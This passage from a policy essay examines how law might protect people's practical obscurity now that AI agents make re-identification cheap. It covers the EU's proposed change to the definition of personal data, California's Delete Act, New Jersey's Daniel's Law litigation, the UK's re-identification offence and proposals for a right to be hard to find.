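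The sentence about later recipients matters more as analysis gets easier. Suppose a small firm that can't identify patients buys coded medical notes, then sells them to a company that runs agents. Under the Commission's text, the small firm could argue that the GDPR didn't apply to its copy, even as it prepared the sale. The law would bind the buyer only once it had the notes, and the buyer might be outside Europe.

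For firms that keep the data, the new definition might change less than its critics fear. Most firms can't identify people when that requires a secret key, but almost any firm can when it takes only a few dollars and a public AI service. The dispute would then be about whether the firm was reasonably likely to try. A firm could point to a policy forbidding its staff to do so, and a regulator would have to judge how much that policy reduced the likelihood.

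The proposal had not become law by early December 2026. On 21 October the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position. The member states kept the existing definition of personal data and added wording on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the plan to simplify the rules had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

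Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its position. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb, examined more than 1,000 amendments that members had tabled to the privacy parts of the package. On 17 November, *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) still described the changes as planned. The Commission's definition looks unlikely to pass in its original form, since the regulators and the member states oppose it.

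The member states were more accommodating about AI. noyb objects that their text would generally make it lawful to process personal data "in the context of AI" without asking the people concerned. White describes the same part more mildly, saying it clarifies the legal grounds for using personal data in AI training while maintaining safeguards. People would keep an existing right to object in some cases. If noyb is right, cheaper analysis could bring more data under the GDPR just as the GDPR becomes less of an obstacle to the companies doing the analysis.

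### Hundreds of opt-outs

Most American states have nothing as broad as the GDPR, and people who want data brokers to stop selling their details often have to ask each broker separately. Brokers sell current addresses for a few dollars, so this arrangement fails people hiding from an abuser. In one American case, a woman moved to another city and changed her name, phone number and career after her former partner came to her with a weapon, but he kept finding her.

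To remove her address, someone in her position has to find out which brokers hold it, follow a different procedure for each, and often send identity documents to companies she has no reason to trust. If 650 brokers each took ten minutes, one round of requests would take about 108 hours. She would then have to start again, because brokers keep buying new data, which can include the address they deleted. Her records may also be linked to those of a parent or flatmate who has not requested deletion.

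The effort it takes to opt out now protects data brokers, much as the effort of searching once protected the people being searched for. Jackson (2026), in *California's Privacy Delete Button*, mentions that reporters found 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code to keep the pages out of Google's results. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* reports that California settled with an Iowa broker accused of demanding unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out.

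California's Delete Act replaces separate deletion requests to each data broker with a single request. A resident enters a name, phone number, email address and other identifiers on a state website called DROP. The site turns them into scrambled codes, and each registered broker scrambles its own records in the same way and looks for matches. A broker that finds a match must delete the record unless an exemption applies. Brokers have to check for requests every 45 days, so the resident doesn't have to keep asking.

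Brokers had to start processing deletion requests on 1 August 2026. ABC7's *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026) reported more than 300,000 sign-ups by mid-July. *DROP FAQ* (2026), from the state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, gives a figure of over 550,000 by the start of October, about 1.4% of California's population. Of these people, 99% had had data deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more.

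These figures show that the system works on a large scale, but they don't measure how hard it now is to find the people who used it. A hundred brokers are only about 15% of the more than 650 on the register. Some of the others had no record to delete, and some were still within the 90 days that processing can take. An abuser may need only one broker that still sells his victim's address to find her.

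The law also has a large exemption for information from public records. A broker can refuse to delete an address it took from a property register, even though the address is what a stalker wants most. By contrast, the GDPR can cover information about an identifiable person even if it is public.

Enforcement depends on brokers identifying themselves. They must register each year and disclose what kinds of data they collect and whether they sold any to governments or AI developers. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warned that some had filed incorrect details, which can cost $200 for each day the error remains. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reported that one Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 over late registration. That equals 182 days at $200 a day. A large broker could easily afford that amount, and a company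 that never registers doesn't receive the deletion requests.

New Jersey has gone further with a data broker law that bans the sale of certain sensitive data. The law took effect in June 2026, but regulators postponed registration until the spring and said that when enforcing the ban they would consider complaints that the law is unclear, according to Law360's *NJ Delays Registry Aspect Of Newly Enacted Data Broker Law*.

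### Daniel's Law in court

New Jersey had already passed a narrower law for people in dangerous jobs. Daniel's Law, named after the murdered son of Judge Esther Salas, lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that a company stop disclosing their home address or unlisted phone number. A company that fails to comply within ten business days owes at least $1,000 per violation. A broker that ignored requests from 10,000 people could owe $10 million, which is a much stronger reason to comply than a fine for late registration.

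Brokers facing dozens of lawsuits argue that Daniel's Law violates the First Amendment, because a home address is a true fact and publishing it is speech. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing their challenge, asked New Jersey's Supreme Court whether a company is liable if it breaks the law without intent or carelessness. The state court answered that people seeking damages don't have to prove anything about the company's state of mind. Legal experts quoted in Law360's *NJ Justices Signaled Likely End To Daniel's Law, Experts Say* thought this answer had probably doomed the law. The Third Circuit was still considering the challenge in September, when it refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the lawsuits (Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*).

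On 27 October another federal appeals court struck down West Virginia's version. Smalley reported in *Court strikes down West Virginia law* (2026) that the judges thought it restricted speech based on content and held brokers liable in too many circumstances. The ruling may influence the New Jersey case but doesn't settle it. The judges noted that West Virginia's law differed from those in more than a dozen other states. For example, officials there could sue a company without first telling it that it was sharing their details, whereas New Jersey requires a request.

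Daniel's Law protects officials but not most people who are in danger from someone they know. Some American legal scholars propose a system like DROP for abuse victims that would also cover public records and information about relatives and flatmates. A victim would make one sworn request, and brokers would have to keep checking new data for her details. Its supporters think that limiting the system to people at risk would help it survive a free-speech challenge, because the state has a compelling interest in preventing violence.

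### Making re-identification a crime

A government can also forbid the analysis itself. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence, punishable by a fine, to knowingly or recklessly re-identify people in de-identified data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. Defences include preventing crime and acting in the public interest. There are separate defences for journalists and for researchers who test whether the de-identification works. A researcher who manages to re-identify someone must normally report it within 72 hours.

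The re-identification offence was written for the release of datasets, such as hospital records, and it fits forum accounts badly. If a woman invents a username, no organisation has de-identified her data, so somebody who works out her name may not commit the offence. The same is probably true of an uncaptioned photograph or an unsigned essay. Most of the people whom agents have made easier to find were never in a released dataset.

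Even where a ban applies, it adds to the attacker's cost only as far as he expects to be caught. The condition from the first section becomes

p × V > C + q × F

where q is the chance of punishment and F is the penalty. Suppose the fine is $10,000 and an agent's search costs $4. If one offender in 10,000 pays, the ban adds $1 to the expected cost. To bring it back to the $500 that a human investigator would have charged, the authorities would have to punish about one search in 20.

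Legal rules are unlikely to protect people nearly as well as practical difficulty, because a search for one person is hard for platforms and AI companies to spot. The victim usually learns of the search only if the searcher acts on the name he found, and by then the searcher can claim that a friend told him.

Companies are easier to deter than individuals. A data broker that sells the names behind pseudonymous accounts has to advertise the service, and an insurer that matches its customers to medical records needs staff who might report it. Both also risk losing more than the amount of a fine. A ban may therefore prevent an open market in re-identification but do little to stop a jealous former partner from unmasking someone's account.

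A ban on re-identification can discourage the people who find weaknesses. Most measurements of what agents can do come from researchers who re-identified somebody, or tried to. The UK's defence for testing helps, but a company embarrassed by the result may dispute that the test was in the public interest, and the researcher has to trust that a court will agree that it was.

A ban on re-identifying people may even shrink the protection that other laws give. In both *Breyer* and *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice treated a legal prohibition on identifying someone as a reason to consider identification unlikely. If a court gave a rarely enforced ban that effect, a company could argue that its data was no longer personal because re-identifying anyone would be illegal. If that argument succeeded, the people in the data would lose their other rights over it and have only the ban to protect them.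 A court could avoid this by asking whether the ban stops people in practice.

### Which step to regulate

Laws can apply when someone collects information, when others get access to it, or when someone uses it. A ban on re-identification regulates the analysis between access and use, which is the step that AI has made easiest and that outsiders are least able to observe.

| Rule on | Example | What it does well | Where it fails |
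|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Barring irrelevant personal details from court filings | Leaves nothing for a later model to analyse | Also removes information that might have been useful |
| Access | Deletion by brokers, or a warrant for location records | Makes a search harder before any harm occurs | Does nothing about copies already in circulation |
| Analysis | The UK's re-identification offence | Leaves the data available for research | Depends on detecting something that happens in private |
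| Use | Forbidding an employer to dismiss someone over a lawful pseudonymous post | Leaves harmless curiosity alone | Comes too late if the use is violent |

The best choice of rule depends on who is searching. An additional fine won't deter a stalker who is willing to commit assault, so rules on collection and access matter most against him. An employer usually has to give a reason for dismissing someone and keeps records that a court can examine, so a rule on use can work even if nobody saw the search. Against a government agency, a rule on use depends on whether anyone outside the agency can check that the agency obeyed it.

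Rules on access to information come closest to restoring the old difficulty, but they hinder a reporter checking a landlord as much as they hinder a stalker. Rules on how information is used distinguish between the two better, since the reporter publishes a story and the stalker goes to someone's house. But a law that applies only after a harmful act loses the preventive effect that Surden valued in practical obstacles.

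### A right to be hard to find

Hartzog and Selinger, who treated obscurity as a matter of degree in their account of surveillance, have since argued that the law should protect it as a right. They want many separate rules rather than one new clause in the US Constitution, which they consider unrealistic. These rules would require governments to avoid unreasonably reducing people's obscurity, stop companies from doing so, and build systems such as one that handles deletion through a single request. They support a complete ban on facial recognition because they expect any permitted use to make wider uses seem normal.

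Hartzog and Selinger argue that people need obscurity to live with dignity, and that it is not just a preference they can trade away. Someone who expects a stranger to identify and record her everywhere may avoid a protest, a support group or a new relationship. They also argue that a long series of small losses can do serious damage, even if each one seems too trivial for a court. As people get used to each loss, they expect less privacy, and a law based on their expectations protects less. Hartzog and Selinger would instead have courts ask whether a new kind of visibility will foreseeably stop people from living freely. This approach would also cover gradual falls in the cost of surveillance, which a test based on one tenfold drop would miss.

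The main objection to a right to be hard to find is that it restricts true speech. An old conviction, the price of a house and the name behind a pseudonym are all facts, and in the United States a law that bans publishing facts because of their subject usually has to pass the strictest constitutional test. Data brokers rely on this argument, but journalists need it too. John Carreyrou, for example, used re-identification to try to name the inventor of Bitcoin, and a contractor accused of bribing a congressman would benefit from a right to be hard to find.

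Defenders of these rules answer that selling an address to anyone with a credit card is trade rather than debate. This argument is easier to apply to a people-search website than to a newspaper that sells subscriptions and publishes a searchable database of court cases. Defenders also argue that a data broker's file reveals more than the separate records it came from. The US Supreme Court accepted that argument for FBI rap sheets in 1989, but the case was about what the government must release, not what a private company may say.

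Vagueness is another problem. If obscurity is a matter of degree, a publisher may not know in advance when information is too easy to find, and a careful one may withhold things it was entitled to print. Rules for particular kinds of data, companies or victims are clearer and more likely to be upheld in court, but they protect fewer people. For example, a deletion system only for abuse victims would not cover the woman with the forum account until someone had found and abused her.
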